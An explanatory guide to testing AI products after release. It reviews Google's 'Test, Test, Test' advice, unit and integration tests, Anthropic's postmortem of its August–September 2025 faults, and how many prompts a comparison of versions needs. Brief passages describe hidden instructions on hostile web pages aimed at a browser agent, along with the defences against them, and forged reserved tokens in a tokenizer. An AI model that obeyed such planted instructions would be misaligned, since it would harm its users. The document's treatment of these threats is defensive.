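# Testing AI systems after release: component tests, user feedback and adversarial testing at large developers

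## What testing after release involves and what Google's guidance says

Developers keep changing an AI product after release by replacing the model, editing the instructions and moving the service to other machines. Meanwhile, users make requests that nobody planned for and attackers try new tricks. Testing after release means checking repeatedly whether the product still does what its developer intends. Large developers publish some of their methods. An early example is Google's *Responsible AI practices*, a page of advice from 2018 with six short recommendations under the heading "Test, Test, Test".

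A system counts as released, or deployed, once it is in at least partial real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses the same definition. A trial version given to one user in a hundred is therefore deployed, and its faults affect real people.

### The model and the system

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Users usually interact with the model as part of a system, the whole product, which also includes instructions, tools, filters, memory, routing and servers. The main instructions form the system prompt, which the developer writes and which comes before the user's message. Tools let the model search or make a payment, filters block certain requests or responses, and routing determines which model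 handles each request. A component is any part of the system that a team can run and check separately.

Suppose a railway company runs an assistant that answers travellers' questions and pays refunds. Even if the model scores highly on a mathematics test, the assistant may pay a hundred times too much because the fare tool returns prices in cents and the system prompt specifies euros. The opposite case is just as common. A model that would explain how to forge a ticket may sit behind a filter that blocks the explanation. A test result for the model may therefore not hold for the system, so readers of a test report need to know first which of the two was tested.

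Google also distinguishes between models and the systems built around them. Its guidance for developers of generative products describes a model surrounded by safeguards and recommends evaluating how the model and system respond together. For its own launches, Google has separate requirements for models, for applications and for the time after launch, according to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). An application open to minors, for instance, may have to meet extra requirements on parental supervision, which would make little sense for a model on its own.

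Every part of the system can change after release, and so can the world around it. New weights can alter every response at once. A sentence added to the system prompt to fix one complaint may make the assistant curt with everybody else. A tool may change without the AI team doing anything, for example when the department that runs the timetable renames a field. New servers, or new software on the old ones, can make the same weights produce different text. Users' questions also change. On the first day of a strike, the railway assistant gets thousands of questions about replacement buses that hardly anyone asked the week before. Attackers learn too, and a request the filter stopped in March may get through in June in another language. A team that tests only when it ships a new version will miss changes that come from outside the team.

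Tests before release cannot cover all this. They mostly take place in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, with inputs that the testers thought of. A generative system can also respond differently to the same request, so one good response proves little. If a fault appears in one response out of a thousand, a team that runs the relevant test 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 100 is 0.905). The team needs roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If users made a million such requests a day, they would meet the fault about a thousand times.

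People may also use a system in ways that no tester foresaw. Google gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on recordings of American adults. It may generally work well for them but fail on teenagers' slang, some regional British accents, or the speech of American adults who stutter, a group its developers had not thought to check.

### The basic kinds of test

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software engineering. A unit test checks one component in isolation. An integration test checks how components behave together, and it should catch faults like the confusion of cents and euros, where the fare tool and the model each work correctly on their own. A regression test is repeated to show whether a change has made something worse, so a unit test that runs again after every change is also a regression test. Software teams commonly run large sets of tests automatically after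 each edit to the code, a practice that the textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* treats as routine.

Conversation makes this harder because a question about missed connections has many acceptable answers, whereas a fare has one correct value that a program can compare digit by digit. Teams therefore maintain a gold-standard test set, a collection of inputs with agreed correct answers or scoring rules. Google's *AI and ML ethics and safety* uses the term "golden datasets". Often a grader does the scoring. This is a model or program that labels responses, for example as correct or as breaking a rule. Graders also make mistakes, so somebody has to check them.

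Once a product is in use, developers can also study production traffic, which consists of users' real requests and the system's responses. This traffic can show drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the system's behaviour. Developers can also use it for experiments. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to the new version first, mainly to catch faults before they affect everyone. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results to see which does better. This requires enough users to measure the difference. If the new version turns out badly, developers can return users to the previous one, which is called a rollback.

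Adversarial testing means giving a system inputs chosen to make it fail. Google describes it as trying to "break" your own application. The people or programs that do this are called a red team. Some developers also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report specified kinds of faults. Third-party testing is a broader term for testing by anyone who does not work for the developer.

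### The six recommendations

Google's "Test, Test, Test" list begins with advice to borrow from the best test practices of software engineering and from quality engineering. The first practice it lists is unit testing, which checks each component separately. For the railway assistant, a unit test would request the fare for a child's return ticket from the fare calculator and compare the result with the published tariff.

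The second item is integration tests, which show how the machine-learning components interact with the rest of the system. For example, a tester asks for a refund in plain words and checks that the right amount reaches the payment service. Google repeats the list under the heading of interpretability, where it extends this item to interactions with other systems and to feedback loops. Its example is a news recommender that suggests a story because it is popular, which makes the story more popular and leads to more recommendations. Testing the recommender on a fixed list of stories would not reveal this problem, which arises when the recommender's output affects its later inputs.

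Google's third recommendation is to test for input drift, meaning unexpected changes in the statistics of the inputs. The railway company could count the languages of incoming requests each day and raise an alarm when Polish jumps from 2 to 15 per cent. This check takes little effort because nobody has to judge the responses, but that also means it can't show whether Polish speakers get bad answers. Finding that out takes a further test.

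Google also advises teams to use a gold-standard set to confirm that the system "continues to behave as expected". The company might keep 500 past questions with agreed answers and run them every week. Google recommends updating the set regularly, partly because users and their uses change, and partly to make it less likely that the developer trains on the test questions, since a model trained on them can score well from memory. Google doesn't mention that updating the set makes scores harder to compare over time. If the system scores 95 per cent on last month's questions and 92 per cent on this month's, the new questions may be harder and the system may not have changed. A team can address this by running both the old and new versions of the system on the new questions, or by keeping some of the old questions in the set.

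The fifth item is iterative user testing. For example, five travellers, including a blind person who uses a screen reader and a tourist who speaks little English, try to claim a refund. The designers fix whatever stopped them and invite five more. Google recommends incorporating "a diverse set of users' needs in the development cycles", so this item belongs to development and does not by itself call for user tests after release. A diverse group includes many kinds of people, but not necessarily in the proportions in which they use the product, as a representative sample would. The five travellers' attempts can show that the refund form doesn't work with a screen reader, but not what share of customers has the problem. Google uses "representative" only for data, asking for representative datasets in training and testing and for evaluation data that resembles the deployed setting as closely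 as possible.

The last item is poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. Universal Principles of Design's *Poka-Yoke* traces the idea to the Toyota Production System. Google recommends building checks into the product so that an unintended failure either cannot happen or triggers an immediate response. In its example, a system outputs no prediction when important input data is missing. The railway's payment service could reject any refund larger than the ticket price, whatever the model has written. This is strictly a safeguard rather than a test, since it acts on every request and not just a sample. It still needs testing, so someone should occasionally attempt an oversized refund and confirm that the service rejects it.

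### What stands elsewhere on Google's page

These six items leave out much of the advice that matters most for a live product. Google organizes the page partly by value (fairness, interpretability, privacy, safety) rather than by stage of work, so the guidance on testing after release is scattered throughout it.

In a separate section on monitoring and updating after deployment, Google tells developers to take account of real-world performance and user feedback, for example from satisfaction surveys, and to reserve time in the product plan for fixing problems, since they will occur. It warns that a quick fix such as a blocklist may not be the best long-term solution. It also recommends that, before replacing a deployed model, a team analyse how the candidate differs from it and how the update will affect the whole system and its users. In an earlier passage on human-centred design, Google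 advises testing on "a small fraction of traffic before full deployment", which is effectively a canary release.

Google's guidance discusses adversarial testers under fairness. It suggests having a pool of "trusted, diverse testers" attack the system and adding adversarial inputs to the unit tests, because a system with a low error rate can still make an occasional very bad mistake, which a targeted attack may reveal but an overall score would not. The fairness section also recommends measuring error rates for each subgroup of users and running a separate set of difficult cases at every update. Running those cases is a regression test, although Google uses that term under privacy, where it proposes repeatedly measuring whether a model has memorised sensitive data. The safety and security section covers internal red teams, as well as contests and bounty programmes for outsiders.

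### How old the advice is

Google published its technical practices on 7 June 2018, the day its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI Principles, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018). The practices already included the phrase "test, test, test" that month. *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists it last among the recommendations on interpretability. By January 2019, readers of a statistics blog at Columbia University were criticizing Google's page of practices in detail in the comments on *Google on Responsible AI Practices*.

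A copy of the English original, Google's *Responsible AI Practices*, is dated 3 March 2019 and contains all six items and the heading on monitoring. The general testing list has not changed in substance between that copy and the version on Google's developer site for China, which is in Chinese and English. Under monitoring, "blacklisting or whitelisting" has become "blocklisting". The lack of change is odd because Google described the document as "quarterly-updated" six months after first publishing it, and repeated the claim in *Responsible AI*, a year after the principles. The version on the Chinese site also has newer passages on generative AI and on Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of security guidance from 2023.

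Parts of Google's guidance are dated. The mistake-proofing example, with its missing input and withheld prediction, fits a program that estimates a number or picks a category better than it fits a chatbot that accepts any text. Google also writes that an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, meaning the outside data, models and software that go into a product, "has not yet occurred" to its knowledge, but that statement is too old to rely on. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a questionnaire that alerts security staff to specific risks, including data poisoning and "model source tampering". The questionnaire doesn't prove that an attack has taken place, but it does show that Google now plans for attacks it once mentioned as a possibility.

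Google's guidance still says that no effective defence exists against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and that developers "in most cases should simply not build systems" where such attacks would probably do serious harm. Yet Google's *Progress Report* (2026) presents an agent in the Chrome browser that carries out tasks on web pages, where a hostile page may contain hidden instructions for it. The safeguards include a second model that can veto the agent's actions, limits on the sites it can access, a detector for hidden instructions, and a requirement that the user confirm payments. Google has either dropped the rule or believes that these safeguards bring the likely harm below the rule's threshold. Either way, the published rule is a poor guide to what Google now builds.

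Google has since written separate, shorter guidance for language-model products. It gives developers who use its Gemini models four steps: understand the risks, consider adjustments, do safety testing suited to the use, then solicit feedback and monitor usage. Google Cloud has a similar four. Both lists make feedback and monitoring a main step, which improves on the 2018 guidance. But neither includes unit tests, integration tests or input drift as a step, so the 2018 list is still more useful for engineering.

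### Advice and evidence of practice

Google's recommendations to others are weak evidence of what it does with its own products. One commenter on the Columbia blog wanted an example of a feature that Google had dropped for failing the policy, and wondered whether the page was "actionable or only lip service". Google had already partly answered this by reporting that, in the six months after its AI Principles appeared, it had conducted more than 100 reviews of projects and deals, changed some of them, and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Those reviews assessed proposals against the AI Principles, so they do not show that anyone ran an integration test or watched for drift.

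Google's later reports address testing after release more directly. In its 2025 answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Google says it runs regression tests on applications after launch and checks whether a known risk in one product has appeared in others. It also describes releasing in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of users. In its 2026 report, Google adds that it studies logs, asks users for feedback and follows social media for signs of trouble, and that one of its red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025.

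These statements describe practice, so they deserve more weight than the advice page. They are still the company's own account, though, and mostly measure activity. An outsider cannot tell from the figure of 350 exercises how many faults the team found, how many it repaired, or whether the repairs lasted. To judge whether the work was done, an outsider would need dated records showing which version of the test set the team used, the results before and after a change, and the decision that followed.

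| Practice | Question | Where Google's page has it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Does each component work by itself? | "Test, Test, Test" |
| Integration tests | Do the components work together, and does the output feed back into later inputs? | "Test, Test, Test"; feedback loops under interpretability |
| Input drift checks | Are users sending something different from before? | "Test, Test, Test" |
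| Refreshed gold-standard set | Does the system still give the agreed answers? | "Test, Test, Test" |
| Iterative user testing | Can people with different needs use the product? | "Test, Test, Test" |
| Built-in checks (poka-yoke) | What stops a failure at the moment it would happen? | "Test, Test, Test" |
| Live trial on a small share of traffic | What goes wrong with real users before everyone has the new version? | Human-centred design |
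| Monitoring and user feedback | How well does the system serve people in real use? | Monitoring and updating |
| Comparison of candidate and deployed model | What will the update change? | Monitoring and updating |
| Difficult cases at every update | Has a change made the worst cases worse? | Fairness |
| Diverse adversarial testers | Whom does the system harm in ways that averages hide? | Fairness |
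| Red teams, contests and bounties | Can a determined attacker make the system misbehave? | Safety and security |

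## Testing components alone and then together

A team needs to know what its components are before it can write unit tests and integration tests, the first two items on Google's list. It can find out by following a single message through the product. Suppose a traveller writes to the railway assistant, "My train to Łódź was two hours late and I want my money back." At least eight components handle that message or shape the response, and the team can test most of them alone.

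Some of these tests make an exact assertion, which fails unless the output matches the one right answer. Others make a statistical assertion, running the component many times and failing if too few results are good. Exact assertions still work well for most of the code around a language model, because it is ordinary software. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes strict assertions as "nearly impossible" for applications built on language models, which is true of the wording of an answer but not of this surrounding code.

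### Eight components and what to assert about them

The request router receives the message first and chooses which server and model will handle it. A unit test gives the router invented requests and checks that its choices exactly match the right destinations. The most useful requests are those just below and just above a limit, such as the length at which a conversation should move to a different group of servers.

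The context manager then assembles what the model will read, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. A test can check exactly whether the assembled text fits the model's limit, still contains the system prompt and the newest message, and includes nothing from another customer's conversation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, includes this last check, for privacy, among its sample tests. The paper deals with agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

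When a conversation grows too long, many context managers have a model summarise the older part, and tests of that summary have to be statistical. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The summary left out the files the agent had already edited, so the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user as if it had just started. A test for this could summarise the same conversation 50 times and count how often the summary lists every edited file.

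Retrieval fetches documents, in this case the railway's compensation policy. Kohl and colleagues suggest an exact test, which is to add a new document and confirm that a query returns it. Checking whether retrieval finds the right document for questions in travellers' own words takes a statistical test. The team might take 200 past questions and require the right document to be among the first five results for at least 190 of them.

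Exact checks on a system prompt can confirm little more than that the date is right and no placeholders are left unfilled. Testing the prompt's effect requires running it with a model, so any useful test is already a small integration test. If the prompt tells the assistant to ask for a ticket number before any refund, the team can send 100 refund requests and count how many responses ask for one.

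The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes as numbers. Encoding "Łódź" and decoding the result should return "Łódź", unless the tokenizer deliberately normalises spelling. Another exact test covers reserved tokens, such as the one that marks the end of the system prompt. If a customer types the characters of such a marker, the tokenizer must treat them as plain text. Otherwise, customers could forge the developer's instructions.

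The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampler picks one. When the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero, the sampler must always pick the most probable token, so a test can check for that exact token. At other settings, a test has to draw many tokens and count how often each one appears. For example, if it draws 10,000 times from three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first should come up about 7,000 times, with a standard deviation of 46. If the test accepts counts from 6,817 to 7,183, four standard deviations either way, a correct sampler will fail only about once in 16,000 runs.

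Tools are the easiest components to test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three sample tests for a web search tool: a normal query returns the expected result, an empty query raises an error, and a failure of the search service produces an error message that states the cause. All three tests are exact, and none contacts the real service.

The safety filter needs two statistical assertions, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. The team measures how many forbidden requests get through and how many harmless ones the filter stops, including some that look suspicious, such as a question from someone who bought a forged ticket. The team can use exact assertions for a short list of requests that the filter must block every time.

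Statistical tests need more runs than people tend to expect. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool called agentrial that runs an agent repeatedly and reports a Wilson confidence interval, a range of success rates consistent with the results. If the railway assistant handles 48 of 50 refunds correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from 87 to 99 per cent. A team that requires a success rate of 95 per cent can't yet tell whether the assistant meets it.

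### Using a scripted model to find the fault

The main benefit of testing components alone is locating faults. If the assistant pays the wrong refund, almost any component could be the cause, and rerunning the whole conversation won't reveal which. Kohl and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that fails to book a flight and a hotel. Testing each part can show whether the credentials were wrong or the flight was unavailable.

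To test the code around the model on its own, engineers replace the model with a mock that returns scripted responses. The mock might output a request to refund €30, and the test would check that the payment service receives exactly that amount. Because nothing is random, the test gives the same result every time. It is also fast and costs nothing in model fees.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, found a privacy fault in this way. Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, saves a history of its actions and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders. The test put an invented secret, "token-123", in a list inside another list, saved the history, and checked that the file did not contain the secret. The check failed because the redaction code skipped nested lists. Browser Use's developers confirmed and fixed the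 fault.

The difficulty is making the scripted data realistic. The Browser Use test could reach the faulty code only if the secret was inside a valid chain of action, model output and history. Unrealistic scripts also cause false alarms. One generated test left a required field out of a tool call and failed because the product had no fallback for the missing field, a case its other code never produces.

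### Faults that appear only when components meet

A mock returns only the responses the tester thought of, but real models produce many others. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs that occur only when the surrounding code mishandles a particular model response. The bugs came from the public issue trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In one Gemini-CLI case, the model wrote a description of a code change that included backticks, the quotation marks programmers put around code. The command shell treats text between backticks as a command to run, so it dropped those words from the description. Separate tests of the model and the shell would have passed, because the description was valid and the shell worked as designed.

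In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent appeared to work normally but gave a wrong result without any warning. The collection covers only bugs that people had discussed at some length, so the share of silent faults among all agent bugs may differ. It is probably higher, since somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it.

Integration tests can still make exact assertions when the model's output varies. For the backtick fault, a test could have the real model write 100 descriptions, pass each through the real shell in a disposable folder, and check that the shell stored exactly what the model wrote. This check doesn't require knowing the text in advance. Kohl and colleagues test a prototype assistant for drivers in a similar way. A customer gives a new phone number in ordinary language, and the test checks the trace, a record of each step the agent took, to confirm that the agent called the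 update tool with that number. The same test works in German or Chinese because it doesn't depend on the wording of the reply.

Teams have to choose how many components to mock. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test reveals little about integration if every component is a mock. They recommend writing many unit tests, fewer integration tests and even fewer tests of the whole product, and running each layer only if the one below it passes. This order saves money, but a team shouldn't treat passing unit tests as evidence that the whole product works.

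Some faults appear only after several components have interacted for a while. In Google's news recommender, for example, suggestions make popular stories more popular. Suppose two stories are equally appealing but one has 11 clicks and the other 10, and the recommender always shows the one with more. If a tenth of readers click on what they see, after 1,000 readers the first story has about 111 clicks and the second still has 10. The integration test therefore has to simulate many rounds of recommendations and clicks, then check, for example, that equally appealing stories reach similar numbers of people.

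Agents have loops of this kind too, because the result of each action becomes part of what the model reads next. In another Gemini-CLI case from Chen and colleagues, the agent tried to replace a passage that did not exist in the file, received an error, reread the file and repeated the mistake until it reached its limit. A test can trigger that error and check that the agent stops or changes its approach after, say, three identical failures.

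### When to refuse and when to carry on

Poka-yoke, the mistake-proofing on Google's list, deals with faults that get past the tests. In Google's example, the system withholds a prediction when an important input is missing. This is useful because many programs will compute an answer anyway, perhaps by treating a patient's missing age as zero, and the result looks like any other. Chen and colleagues report an agent version of this fault in CrewAI. The model left out the name of the agent its question was for, the surrounding code filled the gap with an empty value, and the user got an obscure programming error. Gemini-CLI's developers fixed a similar fault by rejecting any file-reading request that lacks a file path.

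A system fails closed if it refuses to act when something is wrong, and fails open if it carries on. Failing closed also stops some requests that would have turned out well. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that carrying on would produce a wrong result, H is the harm of a wrong result, and C is the loss from refusing a request that would have gone well.

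Suppose the fare is missing from a refund request, the model's guess would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess costs €40 on average. Guessing then costs an average of €12 per request. If passing a request to staff costs €4 when the guess would have been right, and nothing otherwise, refusing costs an average of €2.80, so the assistant should refuse. Suppose instead that the platform number is missing for a train that leaves in ten minutes. The departure time is almost certainly right, and a refusal might make the traveller miss the train. It would be better to give the time and say that the platform is unknown.

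LangChain's parser, the code that extracts the next action from the model's text, was too strict because it accepted only a fixed format. When a user connected a model that replied in ordinary conversation, the program stopped with an error. The report of this fault drew 81 comments and 124 thumbs-up, the most engagement of any in Chen and colleagues' collection. Some later fixes in LangChain made parsing more tolerant, for example by removing a stray label in front of a database query. But tolerance is also risky, since of the 49 bugs in which the model's output did not fit the expected format, 21 caused a crash and 19 a silent error. It seems reasonable to use a tolerant parser when a person will read the result and a strict one when the next step moves money or deletes a file.

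Users can also mistake a missing prediction for a sign of safety. Google uses a fire alarm as its example of a system that should accept some false alarms to miss few fires. If such an alarm followed the poka-yoke example literally and gave no output when a sensor failed, people in the building would take the silence to mean there was no fire. The alarm therefore needs a separate fault signal, as does any system whose users would assume that no output means no problem.

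### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three overlapping component faults that made responses from Claude models worse in live use. None of the faults was in the models' weights.

The first was in the router. From 5 August 2025, it sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text it could read at once) of one million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type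 of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a poor experience throughout while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

The second fault corrupted the output. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

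The third fault was in the sampler. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that on TPUs the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and when that happened the correct token was dropped.

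The engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch, deployed the rewrite on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a different fault. The sampler used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and the compiled version of that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. It rolled the change back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the fault. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault on that model.

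All three faults got past Anthropic's usual checks, which were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Anthropic says the benchmarks missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer may still be right. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on the average score. If misrouting cut a request's chance of a correct answer from 80 to 60 per cent, and 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by more than a point.

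Spot checks were also likely to miss the fault. An engineer who sent 50 separate requests at a 0.8 per cent misrouting rate had a 67 per cent chance of never reaching a wrong server. If all 50 belonged to one conversation, sticky routing raised that chance to around 99 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly why the canary releases failed, but two reasons seem likely. A canary release reveals only problems that the team's measurements can detect, and those measurements were too noisy. A later change to the distribution of traffic also made the routing fault worse, which a canary release of the original change could not have shown.

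Users began reporting problems in early August, before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, listed only two faults on 9 September and omitted the corrupted output.

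Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and began work on tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. These measures address the causes it identified, though Claude Code had further faults in March and April 2026.

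An exact unit test of the router, rerun after the 29 August change, could have caught the first fault if the test used the live configuration. The compiler fault would have been harder to catch. It came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a test of the sampler alone might well have passed. To catch it, the team would have had to compare the fast method with a slow, reliable one on production chips, at the batch sizes that real traffic creates.

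### From the ML Test Score to tests of agents

Google engineers had described several of these weaknesses years earlier. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out 28 tests for machine-learning systems, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. Sculley, a co-author, had already presented the idea in a workshop talk, *What's your ML Test Score?* A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team can't make up for absent monitoring with excellent data checks. A team with 6, 5, 4 and 1 points scores 1, which according to the rubric may indicate "serious holes in reliability".

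Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google. None of the 28 tests was used by more than 80 per cent of them, and integration testing of the full pipeline was much less common than most of the others. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file, which created all of its model's inputs, had no tests at all. Some teams assumed that a larger service upstream or downstream would detect their faults. Many relied on canary releases, which catch some problems, but usually long after the decision that caused them. One of the least used tests, and perhaps the most important, checks that the code that prepares training data gives the same values as the separate code that prepares data in live use. The compiler fault at Anthropic was a related problem, since it also involved two computations that should have given the same result.

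The rubric needs some adapting for today's products. Breck and colleagues had in mind systems that retrain continuously on new data, such as predictors of advertising clicks. A company that rents a language model can't test how its supplier trained it, but the tests for rollback, canary releases and notice of changes in other teams' systems still apply almost unchanged.

Recent studies suggest that the code around language models gets too little testing. Xiong and colleagues examined ten popular open-source agents and found that existing tests ran, on average, only 44 per cent of the lines of code that depend on the model's output. They then inserted small artificial faults, a technique called mutation testing, and the tests detected 34 per cent of them. About a quarter of the faults were in code that the tests ran, but no assertion detected the change, so running a high share of the lines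 is not enough to catch faults.

Results varied widely around the averages. Tests for Moonshot's Kimi Code detected 71 per cent of the artificial faults, while those for Microsoft's RD-Agent detected less than 4 per cent. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test tools, including scripted models and local servers that imitate real ones, which make realistic tests easy to write. Their test generator, which gives a language model guidance on how an agent's components fit together, found 88 previously unknown bugs across the agents, 69 of which developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. However, it detected only 43 of 250 old bugs when given the location of each, so it cannot replace other tests.

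*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 projects, more than the earlier study but in less depth. It rarely found tests for attacks or for failures that involve several tool calls. In 152 projects, an agent could get similar powers by several routes, such as a command line and a plug-in, so a safeguard on one route might not cover another. Both studies are of public code. Large developers may test their closed products better, but Anthropic's postmortem is a reason not to assume so.

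### A test plan for the railway assistant

The railway company could run the exact tests below after every change to the code, the system prompt or a tool, since they take minutes. The statistical tests need many model calls, so the company might run them each night and before each release. The router and sampler tests should also run on the live servers, where a change in traffic or hardware can cause a failure even if nobody has edited anything.

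| Fault | Test that would catch it | Scope | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations go to servers meant for long ones | Send requests of known length and compare each server with the expected one | Router alone, then on live servers | Exact |
| The sampler drops the most probable token | Compare its choice at temperature zero with a slow reference method, at several batch sizes | Sampler, on production chips | Exact |
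| A summary loses the ticket number | Summarise one long conversation 50 times and count the summaries that keep the number | Context manager alone | Statistical |
| Search doesn't return the new compensation policy | Add the policy and query it | Retrieval alone | Exact |
| The filter blocks people who have bought forged tickets | Measure errors on forbidden requests and on similar harmless ones | Filter alone | Statistical |
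| The fare tool returns cents and the system prompt specifies euros | Have the real model process 50 refunds with known fares and compare every payment | Model, prompt, fare tool and payment service together | Exact for each payment |
| The payment service times out after paying, and the assistant pays again | Imitate the timeout and count the payments | Model and payment tool together | Exact, over repeated runs |
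| The fare is missing and the model guesses | Remove the fare, then confirm that no payment leaves and a member of staff gets the case | Built-in check, with the whole product running | Exact |

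## Comparing a changed version with the live one

Once a change has passed its component tests, the team can compare the candidate version with the live one, first on a gold-standard set before any user sees the candidate, and then on a small share of real traffic. In both cases the difficulty is telling a real decline from chance.

### Building and refreshing the gold-standard set

Most of the prompts should come from production traffic, with names and ticket numbers removed. A random sample contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion users send it, so the score estimates how well the product serves users as a whole. The sample should also cover a long enough period. Google gives the example of summer-only data for a product that people use all year. For a railway, such data would leave out requests about snow and the Christmas timetable.

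A random draw contains few prompts from small groups. If 2 per cent of travellers write in Polish, a set of 1,000 prompts has about 20 in Polish, too few for a reliable score. The company can add Polish prompts until it has 200, report their score separately, and still count them as 2 per cent of the overall score. It should also report each kind of error separately, because two groups may have the same error rate even though the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to one and wrongly pays them to the other.

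Hard cases need their own test set and score, because mixing them with typical prompts would distort the estimate for ordinary use. Google advises updating this set as features change and user feedback comes in. If a team fills it with prompts the live version got wrong, almost any candidate will score better than the live version did, because some of those failures happened by chance. Rerunning the live version on the same prompts as the candidate removes this advantage.

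The team should write the scoring rules before it sees any answers. The rule for a question about a fare is the correct number, while the rule for a question about compensation might be that the answer must state the deadline for claims and must not promise an amount. Two people can label the same 50 answers separately, and where they disagree, the rule probably needs rewriting. Google also suggests giving annotators some questions with known answers, to account for differences between annotators.

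If a model grades the product's answers, an update to the grader can change the scores even when the product stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes using human labels as a fixed reference to tell which of the two has changed. The railway company could have its grader rescore 100 stored answers each week and compare the scores with the human labels. The stored answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader.

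Test questions can leak into training if the team publishes them or sends them to a supplier that trains on customers' requests. They can also lose their value when an engineer reads the failed questions and edits the system prompt until the system passes, because that fits the product to the test. To protect the questions, the team can divide them into an open part for daily work and a closed part that only a few people can read. The team runs the closed part before releases and gives the engineers the score but not the questions. It can also check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. If the system scores 94 per cent on the old questions and 85 on the new, while an older model that predates both sets scores the same on both, the old questions have probably leaked.

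Refreshing the test set makes scores hard to compare over time, so a workable compromise is to keep a fixed core and rotate the rest. The railway company might keep 700 prompts as a core and replace another 300 every quarter. The new prompts keep the set relevant, while scores on the core stay comparable between quarters. Rerunning the older version on the new prompts also gives a fair comparison, but if the supplier has retired that model, only scores on the core can be compared.

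The core also becomes less reliable as fares rise and questions leak. The company might replace a tenth of it each year and score the same version on both the old and new core to measure how much the replacement itself changed the score.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the live version answers 80 per cent of prompts correctly, and the company wants to notice if a candidate falls to 77. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size (the power). If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, the number each needs is roughly

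n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for a two-sided 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power. *Statistical primer* has a slightly longer formula that gives nearly the same answer. For this example,

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 prompts per version.

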